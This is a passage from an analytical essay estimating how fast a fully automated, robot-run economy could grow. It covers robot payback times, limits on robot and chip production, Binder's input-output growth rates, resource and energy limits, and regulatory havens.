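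Robots and office work compete for chips, wherever the chips are located. If controlling a humanoid takes a whole AI mind, 10 million humanoids would use half the chips in the running case. If they worked around the clock at human skill, physical and cognitive labour would each rise to 1.65 times their original levels. Output would rise by 31%, barely more than the 29% from using every chip for cognitive work. If each robot needed only a tenth as much computing, the same 10 million would raise output by 43%. A robot arm that tightens bolts presumably needs much less computing than that.

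### Assuming only humanoids

Many estimates include only humanoids because they are the simplest replacement for a person. A humanoid with a person's skills can do the same job using the same tools. Binder calls counting only humanoids a conservative lower bound, because an owner would choose another design only where it was better. For deliveries, for example, self-driving vans make more sense than a humanoid in each driver's seat. Factories could also bolt tools directly onto robot arms instead of giving robots fingers to grip them.

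A scenario with only humanoids will therefore tend to overestimate the cost of automation. It also leaves out the machines that manufacturers already know how to make in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar still expect many early robots to be humanoids, because factories are full of equipment designed for people, but they expect more specialised machines to replace the humanoids later.

The bound applies only once capable humanoids exist. If touch and durability remain unsolved for ten years, a forecast of millions of working humanoids in that decade will be too optimistic, even if vans and robot arms do well. Counting every robot equally would be a different mistake, because most wheeled robots made today are vacuum cleaners.

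### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder's basic calculation assumes a $30,000 humanoid that does work worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year:

Yearly value: $30 × 8,760 ≈ $263,000

Payback time: $30,000 / $263,000 ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks

Nobody sells a robot that can do this. The humanoid in the Chinese car-parts factory described earlier takes more than twice as long as a skilled worker, and robots also need charging and repairs. Halving the skill, so that an hour is worth $15, and halving the hours gives much longer payback times:

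| Price of robot | Value per hour | Hours a year | Yearly value | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30 | 8,760 | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| $100,000 | $30 | 8,760 | $263,000 | 20 weeks |
| $30,000 | $15 | 4,380 | $65,700 | 24 weeks |
| $100,000 | $15 | 4,380 | $65,700 | 18 months |

Even an 18-month payback would be a very good return on a machine that lasts five years. Electricity has little effect on the payback time, since drawing one kilowatt all year costs about $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

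A robot's mind could cost more than its body. In Part 1, Binder puts the cost of an eight-chip server, including its share of the data centre, at $425,000 and its speed at 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, computing adds about $14,000 to the cost of each robot and lengthens the best case from six weeks to nine. But Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply a lower speed, at which each mind needs about four chips, costing $220,000. Most of the money then goes on computing, and the best case lengthens to nearly a year.

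Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot. They multiply a manual worker's yearly wage of about $40,000 by 3 for longer hours and by 2 for higher productivity. The robot therefore produces $240,000 a year and repays its price in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an annual return of 200%, which means a payback time of about six months.

The number of robots would take longer to double than the five months a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year means paying for new factories within that year, which makes that part of the cost ten times as large. Building factories in weeks would be more expensive still, if it is possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore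 lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose wages are part of each robot's cost.

They get a similar result by comparing US manufacturing's yearly value added, about $2.6 trillion, with its $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If factories made only more capital of the same kind, doubling it would take about two years, or a year or less if AI managed the factories better. They put more weight on this method.

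Outside investors could speed up the early growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that when returns are high enough to attract their money, owners don't have to wait for their robots to earn the price of new ones. Later, the growing number of robots would reduce the value of their work. If an hour of physical labour fetched $3 instead of $30, the payback period would rise from six weeks to more than a year.

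### How fast manufacturers could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many units manufacturers make of five types of robot and how fast output is growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
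| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but growth rates differ widely between kinds of robot. Humanoid output is growing quickly from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The ten-month doubling for four-legged robots is better evidence, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

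Newer figures show humanoid shipments still growing rapidly in 2026. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a count of 14,400 shipped by Chinese manufacturers in 2025, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. According to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year. According to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 for the same six months and expects about 60,000 for the year, rising to 500,000 by 2030.

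The two firms disagree more about what the robots do. Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's breakdown, given in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), puts about 13% in manufacturing and 5% in logistics. "Commercial" may include paid performances and guiding visitors, which would explain much of the gap. Manufacturers also argue about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree objects to counting robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels, which include some made by its rival Agibot.

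Growth in industrial robots is much slower. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At the forecast pace, yearly installations would take about ten years to double.

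A sudden leap in robot ability would increase demand enormously, so Denain and Rivière looked at how past shocks affected production. The Second World War raised the growth of US fighter output from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, making the yearly multiplier 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier became about 1.4 times as large. If the multiplier for drone output, now about 1.29 a year, increased by a factor in this range, output would double every 8 to 14 months. The historical cases are a rough guide at best, because the range leaves out US synthetic rubber, where the multiplier rose 4.65-fold from almost no growth, and small drones after the invasion of Ukraine, where it rose only 1.2-fold.

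The faster growth can't begin until new factories are ready. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting a car factory can take 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 10 square kilometres. Their estimate assumes that one US plant will get most of the way to its target of 10,000 robots a year. The plant currently makes 150 to 500 a year, and at that output per square foot, 10 million humanoids a year would need at least 12 times as much space.

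Precision reducers would run out before any other part. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with more force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and a humanoid needs four. Either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

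At full skill and with no downtime, 500,000 humanoids would do the work of 2.2 million people, only about 3% of the running case's physical workforce. But manufacturers can make more reducers, which need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A full year's output of 10 million would do the work of 44 million people, or of 11 million if the robots had half the skill and worked half the hours. Drone makers could respond sooner because they depend less on purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the same date.

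These forecasts assume that people still run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a simple test for when that feedback can sustain itself:

P = (r / δ) × e^(K × a)

Here a is the number of robots in use, r is how many new robots each existing one adds per year when there are few of them, δ is the share that wears out each year, and K measures how much a larger stock helps or hinders production. The stock grows by itself only if P is above 1. For example, if robots last five years and each adds 0.1 robots a year, r/δ is 0.5 and a small stock shrinks without outside help. If every extra million robots raises production per robot by about 10%, P passes 1 at about 7 million robots, and humans would have to keep building robots until the stock reached that size.

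### From yearly doublings to days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double in number faster and faster because manufacturers get better at making them. A learning curve, or experience curve, describes how the cost of a product falls as the total number ever made increases. If cost halves after every k doublings of that total, and halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate, then after n doublings the doubling time is:

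T = T₀ × 2^(−n/k)

T₀ is the initial doubling time, which Davidson and Hadshar put at about one year. Their evidence for k includes estimates of 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy and 3 for the whole economy. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates 1 for robots but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5 for k.

They then estimate how many doublings the Earth has room for. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times as many, which would take 30 doublings. With k at 3, the last doubling would take about 9 hours, and all 30 would take less than five years, because each is shorter than the one before.

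The starting and final numbers are both questionable. The estimate of one year for T₀ covers industry as a whole, which already has 5 million industrial robots and a long history of making motors and gears. A count that starts from 100,000 humanoids includes cheap early progress that those industries have already made. Covering 1% of the land with ordinary solar panels, as in the earlier energy count, would supply about 60 billion robots at Binder's 1 kilowatt each, with nothing left for factories or data centres. These numbers allow only about 14 doublings:

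| Number of robots | Final doubling time, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10^14 | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours | 6 days |
| 5 million to 60 billion | 44 minutes | 16 days | 8 weeks |

So doubling times of weeks don't depend on Davidson and Hadshar's generous endpoints, but doubling times of hours do, unless k is close to 1.

The values of k are also weaker evidence than they look. The figure of 3 for the whole economy comes from data on research spending, not on the number of goods produced, so it applies to robots only if research grows as fast as the number of robots. And when output grows steadily for decades, time and experience increase together, so it's hard to tell which one lowered costs. If part of the progress came from years of testing, fitting 30 doublings into five years would bring smaller savings. AI researchers could shorten some of that testing, but not all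 experiments can be sped up.

Costs may also stop falling. If materials and energy make up 10% of a robot's cost and never get cheaper, the growth rate can't rise more than tenfold, and the doubling time can't fall below about five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

Cheaper machines also still take time to build. In a simple model from Part 3, each unit of capital produces κ units of new capital a year, and these enter service after a delay of τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies:

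g = κ × e^(−gτ)

Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could reduce the average delay for new buildings to two or three months. With a three-month delay for everything, the results are:

| Output per unit of capital, compared with the start | Doubling time without delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 100 times | 4 days | 30 days |
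| 1,000 times | 9 hours | 17 days |

Even if capital became a thousand times as productive, the doubling time would therefore still be more than two weeks. Cutting it to days requires a shorter delay, which is one reason people are interested in much smaller machines.

### Very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they treat a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable limit for robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can do so in under ten minutes. These examples show that physical systems can copy themselves this quickly. They don't set a maximum speed, because a planner, unlike evolution, could accept a large short-term loss to build infrastructure that brings larger gains later.

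But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industry has to mine ore and smelt it into metal. Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, and an economy that runs on them can't double much faster than that until the panels improve. Duckweed collects the energy it took to grow within days, so much faster solar collectors are possible, but nobody knows how to build an industry with collectors that grow like this.

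Part of the speed comes from small size, because small objects have more surface relative to their volume and can take in material faster. An engineer who commented on Part 3 argued that most industrial processes run N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller. He estimated that an economy at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks and then build full-sized goods. He made exceptions for ovens, electric motors and processes that depend on the spread of heat. These exceptions would limit the gain in any economy that works metal.

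Davidson and Hadshar's third stage takes this to the extreme with molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products to atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too thick for so small a space and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that his designs don't need such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, already assemble molecules according to instructions. But ribosomes work in water and make only one class of molecule, so while they are good evidence for faster biotechnology, they are much weaker evidence for machines that could build a motor or a computer chip.

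Molecular machines would also be hard to control. Each is too small to carry an AI mind, so larger computers would have to send instructions to trillions of copies and check them for errors. Davidson and Hadshar concede that even fruit flies, which have brains, can't follow arbitrary programs. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still discuss weekly doubling times and include atomically precise manufacturing as the last phase. A scenario with doubling times that short should specify the technology that makes them possible, since neither the payback time of a humanoid robot nor the output of today's robot factories implies growth nearly that fast.

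## Estimating how fast a machine-run economy can grow

A robot may pay for itself in six weeks, but an economy of robots would take longer to double. Robots are built in factories that use steel and electricity, and the steelworks and power stations need machines and buildings of their own. The economy's growth rate depends on how long this whole system takes to reproduce itself.

### The one-sector calculation

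Suppose first that the economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or add to the stock of machines. Let s be the share of output they reinvest, κ the yearly output per unit of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. The growth rate is then:

g = s × κ − δ

The main assumption of economists' AK model is that each new machine adds as much output as the last. This assumption fails today because new machines need workers, but it could hold if machines supplied the labour too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces several forecasts of explosive growth to this model.

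With κ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1:

All output reinvested: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year, which doubles output in 1.2 years

Half reinvested: 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 a year, which doubles output in 2.8 years

These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. Halving the reinvested share more than halves growth, because some reinvestment only replaces worn-out machines. If people reinvested only a seventh of output, the economy wouldn't grow.

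The value of 0.7 is about right for the United States, which produced roughly $20 trillion in 2017 with $27 trillion of private business equipment and structures. Including public roads, water systems and power companies brings the capital to $34 trillion and the doubling time to 1.4 years. But much of that $20 trillion was services, such as haircuts, which can't be used to build power stations. A better estimate must account for which industries make the things that other industries need.

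### Binder's input-output model

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed tables of what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth that an economy of interconnected industries could sustain if it reinvested everything and kept its methods the same, which is called the von Neumann growth rate.

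An economy with two products shows how it works. Suppose that making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines as capital and uses up $0.20 of electricity. Making $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of machines, in the form of power stations, and nothing wears out. If m and e are the yearly outputs of machines and electricity, and both grow at rate g, then:

Machines: m = g × (m + 4e)

Electricity: e = 0.2m

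Substituting the second line into the first gives m = 1.8 × g × m, so g is 1/1.8, or about 0.56 a year. With free electricity it would be 1. The calculation also gives the right mix of industries, $5 of machines for every $1 of electricity. With any other mix, the economy has too much of one product and has to wait for the other.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 398 sectors of the US economy. The equation is:

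x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. Table A gives what each industry uses up, such as the electricity needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Table B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, and table D gives how much of these it must replace each year. The left side of the equation is everything the economy makes, and the right side is everything it uses, with the whole surplus going into new capital.

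This is an eigenvalue problem whose solution is a growth rate g (the eigenvalue) and a mix of outputs x (the eigenvector). The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate, called the von Neumann rate, goes with a mix in which every sector produces a positive amount.

Binder took the tables from US government data for 2017. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the rate is 0.61 a year. Most plants are idle at night. If they all ran around the clock, with realistic maintenance breaks, the rate would be 0.85. Binder calls this scenario "emergency utilization", after a Census Bureau survey in which factories estimate how much they could produce in a national emergency. With no breaks at all, the rate would be 1.38.

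The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation, at current plant hours, for 18 rich countries using coarser tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with 0.54 for the United States.

### Adding the cost of robots and computers

Labour would not be entirely free, so Binder added two sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. He assumed that a $30,000 robot, working day and night, replaces about four workers who each cost $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about $0.10 of robots for each dollar of annual wages it saves on physical work. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires about $0.05 of data-centre capital per dollar of annual wages.

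These costs lower the rate at emergency utilization from 0.85 to 0.79. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of the fastest-growing economy and data centres 0.5%. Construction accounts for about 20% and machinery for 17%, which is 16 times machinery's present share. Doctors and lawyers have little effect on the calculation because steelworks need few of them.

The estimated computing cost is probably too low. Binder's figure implies that one eight-chip server replaces 130 workers, which requires the chips to run at peak speed. At the speed implied by Epoch's figures for OpenAI, a server would replace about eight workers, and computing would cost about 16 times as much.

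Binder tested a case in which robot bodies and computing both cost ten times more, and the growth rate fell to 0.46, a doubling time of 1.5 years. His table shows that the tenfold increase removes about two-fifths of growth, though he later wrote that it would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still grow far faster than any has before.

### Mining, construction delays and consumption

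Binder then made three further deductions:

| Included in the estimate | Current plant hours | Emergency utilization | No downtime | Doubling time at emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
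| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

For the third row, he doubled the capital needed to extract ores, oil and gas. He uses the same adjustment to allow for replacing fossil fuels, but it's too small for that. His estimates for a fully electric economy, at the equipment costs projected for 2030, are 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. Neither includes construction lags. If lags slow an electric economy in the same way, it would double in roughly 1.6 to 1.7 years.

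Construction lags matter more the faster an economy grows. Steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years adds about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, the same steel put to use at once could have become nearly five times as much capital in those two years. The model multiplies the cost of a capital good that enters service after τ years by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate, so a half-year lag makes a building 34% more expensive when g is 0.59.

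Binder assumed an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last, so the average lag for structures is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. If the average lag were two years, the rate before the mining adjustment would be about 0.48, compared with 0.79 without lags.

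The last row uses a standard formula, the Ramsey rule, for how much a society would choose to consume:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, including the risk that they won't be there to enjoy it. The exponent θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Setting ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5 reproduces Binder's results to within rounding. Published estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2, which would give doubling times between 1.4 and 2.8 years.

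Governments and companies that fear falling behind might reinvest more than this. Binder also estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That matches half of a rate of 0.83, so the estimate seems to leave out lags and costlier mining. Half of 0.59 gives a doubling time of 28 months.

### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy has too many shops and offices, and too few foundries and machine-tool plants. Binder therefore modelled the transition with 71 sectors, assuming that people keep consuming as much as they do now and all remaining output goes into growth.

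Machinery and metal production would double within months, because they are small and the rest of the economy can supply them. Electricity would be the slowest important sector to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. At emergency utilization with no lags, electricity output would double in 2.4 years and double again 1.4 years later. With a half-year lag and a cap of 50% on the share of output invested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Binder summarises this as about four years, then another two.

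Investing less at the start delays the boom by fewer years than one might expect. Suppose investors put a share f of the existing economy's output into a separate automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. The automated sector matches the old economy after this many years:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g / (f × κ))

With g = 0.6 and κ = 0.7, as in the one-sector example, this takes 3.4 years if investors put in 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on equipment and structures, including housing. It takes 7.4 years at 1% and 11 years at 0.1%. In Binder's own version, it takes about five years at 13% and twelve at 0.1%. Demolishing offices and houses for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of these buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

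The transition makes a large difference to the running case. If the 20 million AI minds multiplied at a rate of 0.59 a year from the start, there would be about 380 million after five years. If they multiplied only as fast as electricity in the slower transition, there would be about 50 million. Chips use a small part of all electricity at first, so the number of minds could grow faster than electricity for a while.

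The model probably makes the transition look smoother than it would be, because it assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight directs all investment and that full automation works from the first day. Binder describes a real boom in which investors would bid up the price of machinery and builders' time, and more people might work in factories while it lasted. On the other hand, an economy close to full automation would probably have already started building robots and power stations.

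### Production methods designed for machines

The calculation so far uses the methods of 2017, which firms chose to suit human workers and human wages. Binder also estimated how fast the economy could grow using other existing or past methods. Mines wouldn't need canteens or payroll departments, and excavators wouldn't need cabs. Cutting such costs raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, if construction is as fast as the best current examples and nobody has to wait for permits.

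Old methods would also become useful again. For decades, manufacturers have replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed per unit of output, which is what matters when labour is cheap. Assuming free labour, the growth rate implied by US production methods has more than halved since 1947. For each of up to 97 goods, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

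| Methods used | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, with fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices, cabs and other provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with older methods for goods comparable by weight or energy | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Methods of 2017 with every improvement considered | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with most of the improvements | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

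Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. I trust the upper half of that range more.

The results of seven and nine months are based on physical quantities and on costs that clearly serve only people. The faster results also assume cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. That makes sense in principle, because a machine that lasts 30 years would do most of its work after the economy had outgrown it. But Binder relied on the AI model Claude to set limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get, with no engineering data to support those limits.

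These rates don't account for consumption or for ores and fuel becoming scarcer. With the same Ramsey values as before, growth rates of 1 and 2 would fall to 0.6 and 1.27, with doubling times of about 14 and 7 months.

### Payback times and living things

Shulman reaches shorter doubling times by other methods. By his figures in the 80,000 Hours interview, an H100 doing a skilled professional's work would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous running. Machines with a payback time of P could at best double in number every 0.69 × P, or about nine days in this case.

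This shows that people would be eager to buy chips, even at much higher prices, but not that the number of chips could double in nine days. A wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, however much the buyer pays. The value of the work would also fall as chips became plentiful. At the $27 an hour calculated earlier for the running case, the payback time is already 46 days.

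Solar panels also have to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Shulman says the leading panels do so in under a year, and the best types in sunny deserts in about two-thirds of a year. Even if all their energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could not double in less than five or six months. The actual time would be longer, because the usual figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production.

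Shulman thinks better technology could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. He points out that solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, so another tenfold improvement doesn't seem far-fetched. But much of that fall in price came from cheaper labour, larger factories and better machinery, and the energy needed to purify and melt silicon may not fall as far.

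Shulman's third comparison is with living things. Besides duckweed, he mentions cyanobacteria, which also live on sunlight and can double in 12 hours. Rob Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer, and that human populations grow by only about 4% a year even at their most fertile. Shulman accepts the trend but attributes much of it to scarce food and, for people, to years of learning that a copied AI can skip. Given unlimited feed, chickens bred by farmers outgrow a wild adult in six weeks.

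The chicken depends on feed that a whole farming industry produces. Duckweed and cyanobacteria collect their own energy, but we can't infer from them how long a system of mines, smelters and chip factories would take to copy itself. The input-output model is the only one of these methods that counts everything the machines need, so it is the best guide to the first few doublings. Biology is more informative about technology that nobody has invented, which the model can't describe.

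### Chip factories

Chip production could grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for a second set of factories out of one year's sales, it would have needed about 2.4 times the revenue. Shulman replies that buyers could afford the higher chip prices. Even at three times the price, an H100 chip that did $100 of work an hour would pay for itself in 38 days.

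Money can't solve the whole problem, however, because one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion* is also weak on chipmaking. The government publishes capital figures for only about 70 broad industries, so the paper's model uses the capital needs of an average electronics plant for a chip factory. This may partly explain its low estimate for the cost of computing.

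The world's AI computing capacity already doubles about every nine months, faster than Binder's whole economy would at its growth rate of 0.59 a year, because chipmakers draw on the machines and power of a far larger economy. At that pace, the 22 gigawatts in the running case would grow past the world's present electricity output in about five and a half years. After that, the number of chips could grow only about as fast as the number of power stations.

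### Oil and ores

Oil would run short before gas or coal. By Binder's figures, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that relied on oil could therefore double about twice at most. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate, so the electric growth rates are a better guide after the second doubling.

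Metals limit growth less at first. The copper ore that miners use has fallen from 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, a tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. Below about 0.1%, copper is bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, using cables with about 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Since mining is a small part of the economy, scarcer metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

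That estimate covers an economy up to ten times the present one, which is a little over three doublings. Reaching Shulman's energy budget would take about nine doublings. An economy 500 times the present size that used iron as today's does would mine 1,250 billion tonnes of ore a year and exhaust the 800 billion tonnes in known deposits within eight months. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so it wouldn't run out, but miners would have to process perhaps ten times as much rock for each tonne of iron.

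### Permits and regulatory havens

Rich countries often take longer to approve a power station than to build it, so slow approvals could limit growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman replies that only some places would have to allow fast construction. He gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which has built large cities quickly to attract foreign business. If governments could multiply their people's income a hundredfold by permitting robot factories, he expects that at least one would do it, and that others would then loosen their rules.

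Many countries regulated nuclear power until it was too expensive to build. Shulman thinks they would be less likely to do this to a machine-run economy, because nuclear power offered much smaller rewards. France got cheap electricity from its reactors, but it couldn't supply the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. He thinks the great powers might still agree to slow growth, for instance to one doubling a year instead of one a month. That would take much wider coordination than the national rules that held back nuclear power.

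In its first years, a haven would still depend on other countries for chips, lithography machines and machine tools. The United States and its partners already restrict exports of the first two. Later, land would limit its growth. If the Emirates covered all of their roughly 80,000 square kilometres with ordinary solar panels, at 40 watts per square metre, they would generate about 3.2 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the whole world now produces. A small haven could therefore start an industrial explosion, but growth beyond that point would require the sea or other countries' land.

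### Who would buy the output

During the boom, most output would be machines, which firms would buy to build more machines. Firms would invest only if they expected someone to want the final products. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Households could therefore absorb the first three or four doublings if they had the income.

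Shulman expects people to spend much of the rest on housing and medicine, as they do now when they get richer, and governments to spend heavily on defence. Those are plausible uses for an economy 50 times the present size. At 500 times the present size, most of the demand would probably have to come from computing, military competition or projects in space. If governments and companies didn't want those things, growth could stop well before it reached any physical limit.

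### Whether the model says anything about likelihood

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argues that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. This is a fair description, because the von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum. Binder's claim is also conditional on full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

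The calculation rules out some reasons for expecting slow growth. Someone who accepts that machines will do all the work in mines, factories, power stations and construction can't argue that a shortage of copper or a one-year construction time will keep growth at 3%. Anyone who still expects growth that slow would have to argue that people will consume nearly everything the economy produces, that governments will forbid expansion, or that machines won't be able to do some of the work.

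The last of these may be the most important. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining task. This assumes that all those workers can learn the task and get to where it is done. If the task takes ten years to learn, or only a few thousand people in the world can do it, output would reach the limit much sooner.

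### Time to the energy limit

People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts in total, and Shulman's budget for the Earth is 10^16 watts. If energy use grows in proportion to the economy:

10^16 / (2 × 10^13) = 500, which is about nine doublings

At 1.2 years each, they would take about 11 years, and at one month each, nine months. The table also includes the two lower limits from the earlier energy count.

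| Energy limit | Doublings | At 2.2 years each | At 1.2 years | At 6 months | At 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^13 W, from ordinary panels on 1% of land | 1.6 | 3.5 years | 1.9 years | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 × 10^15 W, with as much extra heat as one doubling of CO2 | 6.6 | 15 years | 8 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 10^16 W, Shulman's budget | 9 | 20 years | 11 years | 4.5 years | 9 months |

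The time needed to reach the limit depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact limit. At 1.2 years per doubling, cutting the limit from 10^16 watts to a fifth of that saves less than three years. If growth starts more slowly, with the first two doublings taking 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in Binder's transition, and the rest 1.2 years each, reaching 10^16 watts takes about 15 years. If machines get cheaper with experience at the rate Davidson and Hadshar consider typical, so that the doubling time halves with every three doublings, nine doublings starting at 1.2 years would take about five years.

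Growth would probably slow before it reached its physical limits. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. With ordinary solar panels, the ninth doubling would cover another 125 million square kilometres, more than four-fifths of the Earth's land area, in 14 months or one month, depending on the doubling time. The best sites would have been taken long before then, and each new panel would displace something that people or machines were already using.

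## Dividing the machines between owners and countries

A country's power over a rival depends mostly on how much more it produces than the rival does. If every country's economy grew 500-fold, everyone could be rich, but no country would have gained power over its neighbours. An estimate of power must therefore divide the AI minds and robots between their owners.

Dividing AI minds among many owners is different from spreading them across many places. One government can run its minds in a hundred data centres, and a single data centre can rent space to a hundred companies.

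### One owner, four blocs or 200 countries

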